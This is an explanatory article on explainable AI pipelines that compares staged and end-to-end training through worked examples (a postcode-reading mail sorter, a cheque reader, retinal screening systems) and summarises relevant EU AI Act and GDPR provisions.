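# Explainable AI as a design goal: building pipelines whose steps and results people can follow

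## What is an explainable AI pipeline?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning, in which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine how a system turns an input into an answer. A large system may contain billions of these numbers, and even the engineers who built it often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Such a system is usually called a black box. Some researchers add a separate method to explain the black box's answers. Others design the system from the start so that people can follow it, often by splitting the work into steps whose outputs a person can read. A system built in such steps is an explainable AI pipeline.

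### The mail sorter

The example here is a machine that sorts letters. It photographs each envelope and uses the image to identify the town the letter should go to.

A pipeline is a system made of stages run in order, each taking the previous stage's output as its input. Each stage has a stated job, input and output. The mail sorter could have three stages. The first finds the postcode on the envelope and crops the photograph to it. The second reads the digits in the cropped picture. The third looks the digits up in a table and returns a town. An intermediate output is what one stage passes to the next. The mail sorter has two, the cropped picture and the string of digits.

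With x for the photograph and y for the town, the whole pipeline is

y = f3(f2(f1(x)))

which reads from the inside outwards. The function f1 finds the postcode, f2 reads it, and f3 looks up the town.

The designer could also train a single neural network, g, on a great many photographs, each labelled with the right town. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic, and training sets the numbers in that arithmetic. The formula shrinks to y = g(x). Nobody tells g that postcodes exist. It may come to rely on the digits, on the handwritten name of the town, or on anything else in the photograph that tends to go with a particular town. This is end-to-end training: adjusting all parts of a system together to reduce the error of the final answer alone. (Engineers can sometimes train the stages of a pipeline in this way too, so the number of stages and the method of training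 are separate choices.)

The formula fits both designs, because a deep network is also a chain of functions, with perhaps fifty layers that each take the output of the layer before. The difference is that nobody has given those layers' outputs a meaning. Anyone holding the envelope can check a string of digits in a second, but a layer's output is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and no fact about the envelope would show that the 412th is wrong.

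Suppose someone in Zürich, postcode 8001, writes to someone in Bern, postcode 3001, and puts both addresses on the envelope. The letter can go astray in at least two ways.

| Stage | Correct run | The reader confuses 3 with 8 | The finder picks the sender's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, find the postcode | picture of "3001" | picture of "3001" | picture of "8001" |
| f2, read the digits | 3001 | 8001 | 8001 |
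| f3, look up the town | Bern | Zürich | Zürich |

Both faulty runs end in Zürich. A single network that made either mistake would also return Zürich, and an engineer would see only that word. In the pipeline, the engineer can tell the two mistakes apart by looking at the cut-out picture. A reader that confuses 3 with 8 probably needs more examples of handwritten digits, while a finder that picks the sender's address needs to learn where the recipient's address goes on an envelope.

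### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A separate method can explain a single network's answer after the network has been trained. This is called a post-hoc explanation. For photographs, it is often a saliency map, an image highlighting the regions that most influenced the answer. Another method, LIME, approximates the large model's behaviour around a single case with a small, simple model that a person can read.

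Such an account should be believed only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the system actually computed. An unfaithful explanation can still look sensible. Suppose the tax office in Bern sends out thousands of grey reply envelopes, and the network has learned to send grey envelopes to Bern. A saliency map that highlighted the postcode would be reassuring but wrong. Researchers found a similar problem in a real image classifier, which had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. An explanation revealed the problem in that case, but experiments are needed to determine how often post-hoc methods do so.

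A system is interpretable by design if the steps a person reads are the steps that produce the answer. The mail sorter qualifies because f3 receives only the digits, so the photograph can affect the town only through them. If the designer also passed the photograph to f3, perhaps to help with smudged postcodes, the screen would still show the digits, and they might still be correct, but the town could now depend on something the digits don't show, such as the colour of the envelope. Judging a pipeline therefore requires checking everything each stage receives, as well as whether its steps are readable.

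Many writers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but a 2020 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguishes them. It defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works, and explainability as the level of understanding of how the system came to a given result.

### The process, the result, and who is reading

A person might want to follow the process (how the system computed the answer) or the result (what the answer means and what would have changed it). For the mail sorter, the two are closely linked. The process consists of the cut-out picture, the digits and the row of the table. The result is a town, which everyone understands, and it is easy to see that a 3 in place of the 8 would have sent the letter to Bern.

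In other systems, a person may understand only the process or only the result. Suppose a bank's pipeline adds up an applicant's debts, divides them by income and converts the ratio into a score of 412. The applicant could check every step of this arithmetic and still not know whether 412 is a bad score, or whether paying off a credit card would raise it above the bank's threshold. The bank could also truthfully tell the applicant that another 200 euros of monthly income would have secured the loan, without explaining how the system works. Readable stages mostly help people understand the process. To understand the result, people also need someone to explain the scale of the final answer and work out what would have changed it.

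How much of either a reader needs depends on the reader's job. The developer who repairs the mail sorter wants the intermediate outputs of thousands of misdirected letters, stored in a form that a program can search, and has days to study them. The operator at the sorting desk has one letter and a few seconds. Seeing the digits beside the picture helps the operator decide whether to accept the machine's reading or type in another. A person whose court summons went to the wrong town and arrived after the deadline has no access to the machine and probably no interest in it, but wants to know what went wrong in this one case and on what grounds to complain. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who get no reasons for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing cannot challenge those that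 are unfair, discriminatory or mistaken.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the legal definitions. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A developer usually works for the provider and an operator for the deployer. The person affected often has no contract with the provider.

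### Three senses of "transparent"

People who ask for a transparent system may want different things. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, distinguished three of them in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

Lipton calls the most demanding kind of transparency simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the answer in a reasonable time. This depends on the model's size as much as its type. A person could work through a decision tree with five branches but not one with fifty thousand, so Lipton denies that trees, rule lists or linear formulas are transparent by nature. A small neural network may be easier to work through than a huge list of rules.

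A model is decomposable if each input, number and calculation in it makes sense on its own. A model with obscure inputs fails this test, however simple the rest of it is. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single best solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks, so an engineer who retrains one cannot be sure in advance what the result will be.

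The mail sorter meets these criteria unevenly. Its last stage is a table in which a person can look up a postcode as easily as the machine can. The stage that reads digits is probably a neural network with many thousands of numbers in it. Nobody could simulate it by hand, its individual numbers mean nothing to a reader, and its training comes with no guarantee. The pipeline as a whole is therefore not simulatable, and it is decomposable only at the level of stages.

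Being able to read what passes between stages does not explain what happens inside each one. If f2 returns 8001 for a neatly written 3001, the intermediate outputs show that f2 failed, but not why it took the 3 for an 8. To find out why, the engineer still has to examine a black box, though a smaller one with a narrower job. How much explainability a pipeline gains therefore depends a good deal on where the designer divides it. Postcodes make this easy because people invented them to be read, but many tasks have no such readable intermediate result.

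### From printed rules to learned features

The earliest systems that explained themselves relied on knowledge that people had written down. MYCIN, an early 1970s research system for diagnosing bloodstream infections, applied hand-coded rules and could print the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. The printout was more or less automatically faithful to how MYCIN had reached the diagnosis, because the program worked by applying those rules, but it was not always a good explanation. When researchers turned MYCIN into a teaching program called GUIDON, they had to add rules about strategy, because the medical rules alone did not show students how to go about a diagnosis. In the 1980s, truth maintenance systems went further than printing rules by recording which assumptions each conclusion rested on, so that a program could trace any conclusion back to its grounds.

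Engineers had long decided by hand which features of an image a program should measure, such as strokes, corners or loops. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network that learned its own features from images of handwritten American zip codes, and in the 2010s much larger networks of this sort became the standard method for image and speech recognition. Accuracy rose, but programs no longer printed a trace of their steps. Researchers had begun trying to extract readable rules from trained networks by the 1990s, but wider demand for explanations came later, partly from public worry about bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran an explainable AI programme to develop models that users could understand without a large loss of performance. It funded both models with a readable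 structure and methods for explaining opaque ones.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit applicants or screen job applicants. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires providers to design these systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's means of explaining its output. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. *Article 86* gives the person affected by a decision a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no other EU law already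 grants the right. None of these articles prescribes a pipeline. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, moved some of the dates. In the version on EUR-Lex, Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date of August 2026 still stands. On that reading Article 86 already applies, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then. The General Data Protection Regulation provides an older and clearer right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted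 that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

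## How does training in stages differ from training end to end?

Engineers train a neural network using a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. The training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numbers to lower the loss. In a system with several stages, the designer has to choose which outputs the loss measures. Two systems with the same diagram of stages can differ in this choice, so an intermediate output that a person can trust in one may be meaningless in the other.

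### Four regimes

A simplified version of the mail sorter has two stages. The first, r, reads the postcode from a photograph x, and the second, t, turns the postcode into a town. Suppose there is no table of postcodes, so t, like r, is a network that has to learn from examples. Each example consists of a photograph x, its correct postcode c and its correct town y. Lc is the error in the postcode and Ly is the error in the town, each summed over all the examples. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares four ways of training such a pair, using networks that first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from them.

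| Regime | Loss for the reading stage r | Loss for the town stage t |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Lc(r(x), c) | Ly(t(c), y) |
| In sequence | Lc(r(x), c) | Ly(t(r(x)), y), with r fixed |
| Joint | Ly(t(r(x)), y) + λ·Lc(r(x), c) | the same sum |
| End to end | Ly(t(r(x)), y) | the same loss |

When the designer trains the stages separately, two teams can work at the same time, but t learns only from correct postcodes. In service, t receives whatever r returns, including mistakes. If r misreads 8001 as 0001, which belongs to no town, nothing in t's training determines where the letter goes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch between training and use, and adds that separately trained systems tend to perform worse.

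Training in sequence removes the mismatch. The designer trains r as before, freezes its numbers, runs it on the training photographs and trains t on the output. If r often returns 0001 for a handwritten 8001, t can learn that 0001 means Zürich. But t then fits one particular r, so an engineer who later installs a better reading stage may have to train t again.

Joint training adjusts both stages at once. The designer picks a positive number, λ, that sets how much an error in the postcode counts relative to an error in the town. End-to-end training ignores the postcode error, so nobody has to type in the correct postcode for every training photograph. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training becomes end-to-end training when λ shrinks to zero, and approaches training in sequence as λ grows without limit.

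### What the gradient carries back

The training procedure works out its changes from the gradient, a list of slopes giving how fast the loss rises or falls as each number changes. Let w be any one of the numbers inside r. In the separate and sequential regimes, its slope is

∂Lc/∂w = (∂Lc/∂r) · (∂r/∂w)

and in end-to-end training it is

∂Ly/∂w = (∂Ly/∂t) · (∂t/∂r) · (∂r/∂w)

The first formula includes the correct postcode through Lc, and the slope falls to zero once the digits are right, regardless of which town t outputs. The second formula doesn't include the correct postcode, and training changes r only in ways that improve the predicted town.

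As a result, the digits r returns can differ from the ones written on the letter. Suppose r returns 8 for every 3 and 3 for every 8, while t sends 8001 to Bern and 3001 to Zürich. Every letter still arrives, and the loss is as low as it would be with the correct digits, so the gradient doesn't push r towards them. The same holds for any recoding by r that t can undo. Since the intermediate output of a network is usually a list of decimal numbers, there are endlessly many such codes, and people can't read most of them.

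With end-to-end training, r can also learn to use information from elsewhere on the envelope. Suppose a sender writes "3001 Zürich", with the wrong postcode, and the training example gives Zürich as the correct town. Training will favour an r that uses the town name to return 8001, because that sends the letter to the right town even though it misreads the digits.

In joint training the two losses conflict over this envelope. Let v be the value, between 0 and 1, that r gives to "the first digit is an 8". The correct reading is 0, and the value that gets the letter to Zürich is 1. If both errors are squared distances and t stays fixed, training minimises

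(v − 1)² + λ·(v − 0)²

which is smallest at v = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 100 the output is about 0.01, an honest reading. With λ = 1 it is 0.5, and with λ = 0.01 it is about 0.99, almost as far from the truth as in end-to-end training. So joint training does hold an intermediate output to its label, but only as firmly as λ allows.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found this in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. Radiologists had labelled each X-ray with ten clinical signs. The researchers built models that had to predict the grade through just one sign, and compared them with a predictor given the radiologists' own value for that sign. If a model's intermediate output contained only the sign, its error should be about the same as the predictor's, which was typically between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, depending on the sign.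 The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten signs, so the single number evidently contained a good deal of other information about the grade. The models trained separately or in sequence had errors fairly close to the predictor's. The size of the effect would differ elsewhere, because a bottleneck one number wide is an extreme case and λ was 1 throughout.

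A model can be trained with a two-term loss and still have no intermediate output. In *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a driving network to choose both among four actions and among 21 explanations, such as "traffic light is red". Their loss adds the error in the action to the error in the explanation, much as in joint training. But the network computes the two outputs separately from the same internal features. If an engineer changed the explanation from a red light to a green one, the car would still stop, because the action does not depend on the explanation.

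### A cheque reader trained as a whole

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) applied end-to-end training to a chain of stages in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. Engineers at the time typically tuned each stage outside its context, assembled the system and then adjusted some settings by hand, which LeCun and colleagues called tedious and almost certainly suboptimal. Labelling was also difficult. A stage that cuts a handwritten number into characters will make some bad cuts, and somebody has to label them so that the next stage can learn to recognise them as bad. It is not obvious whether the right half of a badly cut 4 should be labelled as a 1 or as no character at all.

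They solved this by making every stage differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input or settings produces a small, calculable change in its output. The slopes can then be passed back from the last stage to the first using the chain rule, as they were from t to r above, so the designer needs labels only for the final answer.

The cheque reader had five stages:

1. Find the areas of the cheque that may contain the amount.
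2. Cut each area into possible characters.
3. Score each piece as one of 95 printable characters or as rubbish, using a network called LeNet-5.
4. Keep only the strings that form a valid amount.
5. Pick the string with the lowest total penalty.

The stages passed each other graphs of many possible readings, each with a penalty, instead of a single best guess. The team set the first two stages by hand and trained LeNet-5 on labelled characters. They then trained the system on whole cheques labelled only with the amount, but even then they could practically pass gradients back only as far as the cutting stage.

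On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82 per cent correctly, got 1 per cent wrong and rejected the rest, while its predecessor had read 68 per cent correctly at the same error rate. That gain is poor evidence for global training, because LeCun and colleagues attributed it mainly to a larger recogniser, better use of the grammar of amounts and a system that was easier to adjust. They called the role of global training minor because it had adjusted only a small subset of the settings. Their handwriting recogniser for pen computers provides a better test. It was trained first on single characters, and further training on whole words then cut the share of misread words from 4.6 to 3.2 per cent with a dictionary of about 25,000 words, or from roughly 40 mistakes to 28 on 881 test words.

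Even in global training, a character label in the middle of the cheque reader could hardly lose its meaning. The grammar in the fourth stage was fixed, and the final answer was itself a string of characters, so a recogniser that swapped 3s and 8s would have produced wrong amounts. Similarly, if t in the mail sorter were the official postcode table, r could not learn a private code. But r could still return 8001 for the envelope marked "3001 Zürich", since that gets the letter to the right place.

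### What a fixed interface discards

By fixing the form of an intermediate output, a designer also decides what the later stages will never receive. Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. According to the data-processing inequality, if a stage computes Z from X and from nothing else that bears on Y, then

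I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

Suppose half the letters go to Bern and half to Zürich, so identifying the right town takes one bit of information. Every envelope shows the town's name clearly, so the photograph contains the full bit. But the postcode is smudged on one envelope in five, and the reading stage returns a question mark for those, so its output contains only 0.8 of a bit. Even the best possible town stage has to guess on the smudged fifth and will misdirect one letter in ten, however long it is trained.

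In self-driving cars, the first stages commonly reduce moving things to a list of boxed objects. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, give the example of a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may be less risky. For a staged system to handle both cases, the perception engineers must have included "ball" among the objects to detect, and the control engineers must have set a different penalty for hitting it in each setting. Tampuu and colleagues also describe a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A list of object positions leaves out the reflection, but a network trained end to end could learn to use it. They add that the list often omits the detector's uncertainty about what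 it has found. These examples don't show how often such cases arise.

Designers can add information to the interface. They can add balls to the list, or pass on several rival readings with their scores, as the cheque reader did. But somebody has to foresee the need for each addition, which is hard for unusual road situations.

The data processing inequality is also less relevant in practice than it seems, because it concerns the best possible later stage, and a real one has to learn from a limited number of examples. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025), Turgeman and Tirer first prove the expected result, that no processing of the input can improve an ideal classifier. They then study a classifier that estimates the centres of two classes from training examples and assigns each new point to the nearer centre. Its estimates are slightly off in every dimension,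 and these errors add up, so a first step that removes dimensions without moving the centres closer together reduces the total estimation error. When both classes have equally many examples, such a step lowers their approximation of the classifier's error rate for any finite training set. In one simulation with 10,000 examples, cutting 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 removed about 6 per cent of the mistakes. The benefit shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

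The proof assumes round clouds of data points with equal spread, but Turgeman and Tirer saw the same rise and fall with real photographs to which they had added noise. Denoising the photographs first helped a deep network classify them. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 clean images that the classifier never received, so it added information from outside the labelled examples. Converting the same photographs into lists of learned numbers helped more than denoising did, even though no person could read those lists, so readability did not explain the benefit.

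### How many examples the final answer requires

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that training end to end may need far more data than training in stages. Both worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and were concerned with extremely small failure rates. Suppose a car may fail in at most one situation in a billion. A system that fails twice as often as this limit allows still fails only once in 500 million situations. A test with far fewer situations will probably show no failures by either system, so engineers cannot tell which one meets the limit. In general, the number of examples the test needs is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted failure rate.

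Stages offer a way round this if an accident requires several events to coincide. A collision might need a vehicle in a dangerous position, a camera that misses it and a radar that misses it too. Engineers can measure how often each event occurs on its own and multiply:

P(accident) ≤ c^T · P(z1) · P(z2) · … · P(zT)

Here z1 to zT are the T events, and c limits how much more likely each becomes once the others have occurred. If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 in a billion billion. By their formula, seeing none of the three events in roughly 23 million test situations would support that figure with 99 per cent confidence, whereas a direct test would need something like a billion billion situations.

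The rate at which both sensors fail together depends heavily on c. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million. If their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a trillion. But if heavy snow causes most of the failures, and the radar misses one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses, the rate is one in ten million, so c, the ratio of the two rates, is 100,000. To measure c, engineers would have to observe joint failures, which are too rare to observe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a reason to expect a low c for cars directly ahead, which are easier to detect than cars at the roadside.

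The saving also comes more from redundancy than from the stages themselves. In the mail sorter, a single bad stage misdirects a letter, so failure rates add up instead of multiplying, and three stages that each fail on 1 per cent of letters together misdirect about 3 per cent. The bound for a complete car has a further term for failures that occur even when every part works properly. The paper assumes that this term is close to zero and gives an exploding tyre as an example. The ball in the road belongs in the same term, because every detector may be working properly when nobody has put balls on the list. The proof is about testing a system. The authors expect that training one end to end takes several orders of magnitude more data still, but they do not prove it.

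Later theory has studied training directly, for systems that reach an answer by applying one learned step many times. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that if the training examples include the correct result of every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps, provided the family of possible steps is limited enough to be learnable at all. With final answers alone, the number grows at most in proportion to the steps, and for some families it does grow that fast. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) bounds the gap:

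m_answers(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) · (1 + m_steps(ε/24))

M is the number of steps, and m is the number of examples that bring the error down to ε with either kind of label. In the proof, the learner tries every way of filling in the missing results. Each step yields a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(nM) ways to do this for n examples with M steps each. This produces a list of candidate systems, and the learner uses fresh examples to choose one that gives good answers. The number of examples needed to choose well grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and so in proportion to nM.

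These results support Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua on the value of labels for the steps, but here the penalty for doing without them grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an exception, a family in which every possible step, applied twice, leads to the same answers. A learner therefore needs no examples to get the answers right but a great many to learn the step. Similarly, a mail sorter would never have to read a digit if every letter went to Bern. The theory assumes one repeated step and correct labels, so it applies only loosely to a pipeline whose stages do different jobs.

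### When training on the answer alone gets stuck

A computer may be unable to find the solution even when it has enough examples. With 100 examples of ten steps each, the guessing method above would have to try 2^1000 possibilities. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, learning something as simple as a repeatedly applied linear classifier from final answers is computationally hard, even where learning it from labelled steps is easy.

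Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, showed that stages that are easy to train alone can be hard to train together. He built a small network with 94 adjustable numbers that had to copy its input, one of ten symbols, through a narrow middle layer. One such stage was easy to train. When he stacked several and trained them together, each added stage increased the effort about tenfold, and with five stages, eight runs out of ten had failed after a billion gradient computations. He then placed copying stages on top of a network that recognised handwritten digits with about 99.3 per cent accuracy on its own. With two copying stages, only three runs in ten learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, none learned anything. The gradients that reach an early stage have passed through all the later ones, and while those stages are still random, the gradients give almost no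 useful direction.

His other experiment had two stages that depended on each other. A simulated robot had to plan five moves across a small grid. One stage learned how the grid responds to moves, and the other learned which moves to choose. Training both stages together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. Training the first stage on random moves, and then training the second, worked without trouble.

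Glasmachers calls his examples somewhat contrived and presents the paper mainly as a position statement. The experiments assume random starting values and stages that pass everything through a narrow layer, with no shortcut connections to carry gradients around them. Engineers have since routinely trained networks of fifty or more layers end to end, usually with such shortcuts, so depth alone is not a barrier. The hardness proof suggests that the worry about end-to-end training is justified for some tasks, but it does not identify which real systems are affected. Where joint training does stall, Glasmachers advises training simple stages first, independently of the rest. LeCun and colleagues had done much the same with their cheque reader, training its recogniser on labelled characters before training it on whole cheques.

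## What can be traced when a staged system gets a case wrong?

When designers train a stage on its own labels, anyone who knows the correct output for a case can check that stage separately by comparing its output with the correct one. Doing this for each stage in turn is the simplest form of error localisation, the search for the stage whose output caused a wrong final answer. The search worked well in a retinal scanning system from 2018.

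### A change of scanner

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends how urgently a patient should see an eye specialist. DeepMind, an AI company, built it with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The input is an OCT scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made with near-infrared light. One neural network labels each point of the scan with one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a pathological tissue or an image artefact. A second network takes the resulting tissue map and returns one of four recommendations, from "urgent" to "observation only".

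The team first trained the mapping network on 877 scans, in each of which people had labelled about three of the 128 slices by hand. The team then ran that network on 14,884 scans with known referral decisions and trained the second network on the resulting maps. On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong recommendation for 5.5 per cent. The two best specialists, working from the same scans, were wrong for 6.7 and 6.8 per cent. A network trained end to end also had an error rate of 5.5 per cent.

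When the team tried the system on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's device, the error rate rose to 46.6 per cent. Tissue looked different in the new scans, and the tissue maps showed that the mapping network had mistaken some of it for extra layers of retina. The team had trained five copies of the mapping network, whose maps normally agree wherever the image is clear. On the new scans the five maps differed strongly, which was a second warning sign.

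The team labelled slices from 152 scans made on the new device and retrained the mapping network on old and new scans together, leaving the second network unchanged. The system then got 4 of the 116 patients (3.4 per cent) wrong. Since only the mapping stage had changed, this is good evidence that the fault lay there. The repair also required no new scans with known referral decisions, which an end-to-end network would have needed for retraining.

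If the map had been right but the recommendation wrong, the error could have been traced only as far as the second network, which is itself a black box.

### A pipeline that ends in arithmetic

Karuppannan and colleagues (2026), in *A Stage-Wise Explainable Pipeline for Arteriolar-to-Venular Ratio Estimation and Retinopathy Screening*, replaced that last network with a division and a threshold. Their pipeline uses ordinary colour photographs of the back of the eye to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to the retina's blood vessels. It imitates how trained graders compare the widths of arteries and veins near the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A healthy artery there is about two thirds as wide as a vein, and the ratio falls if the arteries narrow or the veins widen.

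The pipeline has five stages, and each saves its output to disk:

1. Clean up the photograph by removing the black border, keeping only the green channel and raising the contrast. The output is a picture.
2. Find the vessels. The output is two masks, which are pictures that give a class for each pixel. One mask separates vessel from background, and the other separates arteries from veins.
3. Find the optic disc. The output is a circle.
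4. Measure the vessels that cross a ring around the disc. The output is a table of widths, with a reason for every measurement the program rejected.
5. Compute the ratios and compare them with a threshold. The output is a number and a decision.

The second stage uses separate masks because finding a vessel's edge is easier than telling an artery from a vein. The vessel mask alone determines the edges and therefore the widths. The other mask supplies only the type. Each connected piece of vessel is labelled an artery or a vein if at least 60 per cent of its classified pixels are of that type, and is otherwise left unassigned.

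To measure a width, the fourth stage draws a circle around the disc and finds the two points, A and B, where the circle crosses the edges of a vessel. If the vessel runs at a slant, the distance from A to B is larger than the true width. The program therefore keeps A fixed and moves B along the edge, pixel by pixel, until no neighbouring pixel is closer to A. Without this correction, the pipeline missed two diseased eyes that it otherwise caught.

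The program repeats the measurement on 21 circles, with radii from two to three times that of the disc. On each circle it takes the two widest arteries, a1 and a2, and the two widest veins, v1 and v2, and computes

AVR1 = a1/v1 and AVR2 = a2/v2

The final value of each ratio is its median over the circles that gave usable measurements. The pipeline flags the eye as diseased if

min(AVR1, AVR2) < 0.67

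The rule uses the smaller artery-to-vein width ratio because narrowing may affect only one artery. If the arteries are 16 and 12 pixels wide and both veins are 20, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.6. Their average of 0.7 would pass, but the rule flags the eye because of the narrower artery.

Karuppannan and colleagues tested the pipeline on 30 photographs from the public HRF collection, 15 of healthy eyes and 15 of eyes with diabetic retinopathy. The pipeline classified 29 correctly, an accuracy of 96.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 83.3 to 99.4. With so few images, the true error rate could be as high as one in six. The pipeline flagged all 15 diseased eyes and one healthy eye, image 15_h.

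The paper also reports 94.8 per cent accuracy on MESSIDOR, a collection of 1,200 photographs. Karuppannan and colleagues extrapolated this figure from the error rates on a subset, and say they have yet to confirm it on all 800 images in the task. Those 800 come only from the lowest and highest grades of disease, so the figure would not measure how well the pipeline detects mild retinopathy.

### When there is no answer

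If the fourth stage finds fewer than two arteries or two veins in the ring, one of the ratios cannot be calculated and the pipeline returns no decision. Withholding an answer when an intermediate output is missing or unreliable is called abstention. Human graders do something similar, as in *Retinal Vascular Caliber and Its Ocular and Systemic Correlates in Children*, where researchers excluded photographs whose main vessels they could not measure.

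An end-to-end classifier can also abstain, for example when its probability is close to one half, but the clinic can't tell from a probability of 0.52 what to do next. In the staged system, an operator can open the mask. If half the ring is out of focus, the clinic can take another photograph, and if the second artery is clearly visible but unassigned, a person can label it.

The accuracy of a system that abstains means little without its coverage, the share of cases it answers. When Karuppannan and colleagues measured on a single circle, at 2.25 disc radii, accuracy was 95.2 per cent, almost as high as with the full design of 21 circles. But the single circle gave an answer for only 21 of the 30 eyes, and 20 of those answers were right. The full design gave an answer for every eye, and 29 were right. A clinic using the single circle would have had to examine nine more eyes by hand. Karuppannan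 and colleagues promise to report coverage beside every accuracy figure, but they give none for MESSIDOR.

The full pipeline answered all 30 cases in the HRF test, so the test provides no evidence on whether abstention catches cases the pipeline would otherwise get wrong. Karuppannan and colleagues expect problems in the learned stages to show up as lower coverage "rather than confident wrong diagnoses". That holds when measurements are missing, but wrong measurements can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose an eye has arteries 15 and 14 pixels wide and veins 24, 22 and 18 pixels wide. The ratios are 0.63 and 0.64, so the pipeline flags it. If the second stage labels the 22-pixel vein as an artery, the widest arteries are now 22 and 15, the widest veins are 24 and 18, and the ratios are 0.92 and 0.83. Because there are still at least two vessels of each type, the pipeline doesn't abstain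 and classifies a diseased eye as healthy.

This kind of mistake is plausible. The networks that separate arteries from veins were trained on a different set of photographs, DRIVE, and correctly labelled only 71.2 per cent of the pixels along the centre lines of the wider vessels in HRF. The vote over whole pieces of vessel should correct many of these errors, but if most of a piece is labelled wrongly, the whole piece will get the wrong label.

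### The trace of image 15_h

For the one healthy eye that the pipeline flagged, Karuppannan and colleagues went through the outputs in order.

| Stage | What they found for image 15_h |
|---|---|
| Vessel masks | Main vessels correctly labelled, no artery and vein visibly swapped in the ring |
| Optic disc | Centre and radius correct |
| Widths | Arteries narrow relative to veins on 16 of the 21 circles |
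| Ratio and decision | 0.645 and 0.644, both under 0.67 |

The trace narrows the search for the error. A misplaced disc would have shifted the ring, and anyone can check the circle against the photograph. A trained reader would also see a swapped artery and vein. The last stage only divides and compares, so its result followed correctly from the widths it received.

The remaining possible source of error is the widths, which people cannot judge by eye. The arteries would have to be about 4 per cent wider to bring the smaller ratio up to 0.67. On one of the circles, the arteries were 17.0 and 14.9 pixels wide, so 4 per cent is between 0.6 and 0.7 of a pixel. A vessel mask that looks perfect could easily be wrong by that much. The visual check of the second stage therefore rules out a swapped vessel, but not an edge drawn slightly too far in.

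The paper is inconsistent about the cause. In analysing the case, the researchers write that the data cannot show whether the arteries were truly narrow or the measurement was at fault. But a figure caption reads "The arteries are genuinely narrow", and they later treat this as established. The evidence supports the more cautious statement, because the researchers had no reference widths for any of their datasets. They also ran the measuring stages on 22 photographs from another collection, LES-AV, using the artery and vein masks supplied with it. They got a ratio for every eye, with a median of 0.818, but nobody had independently measured those vessels either.

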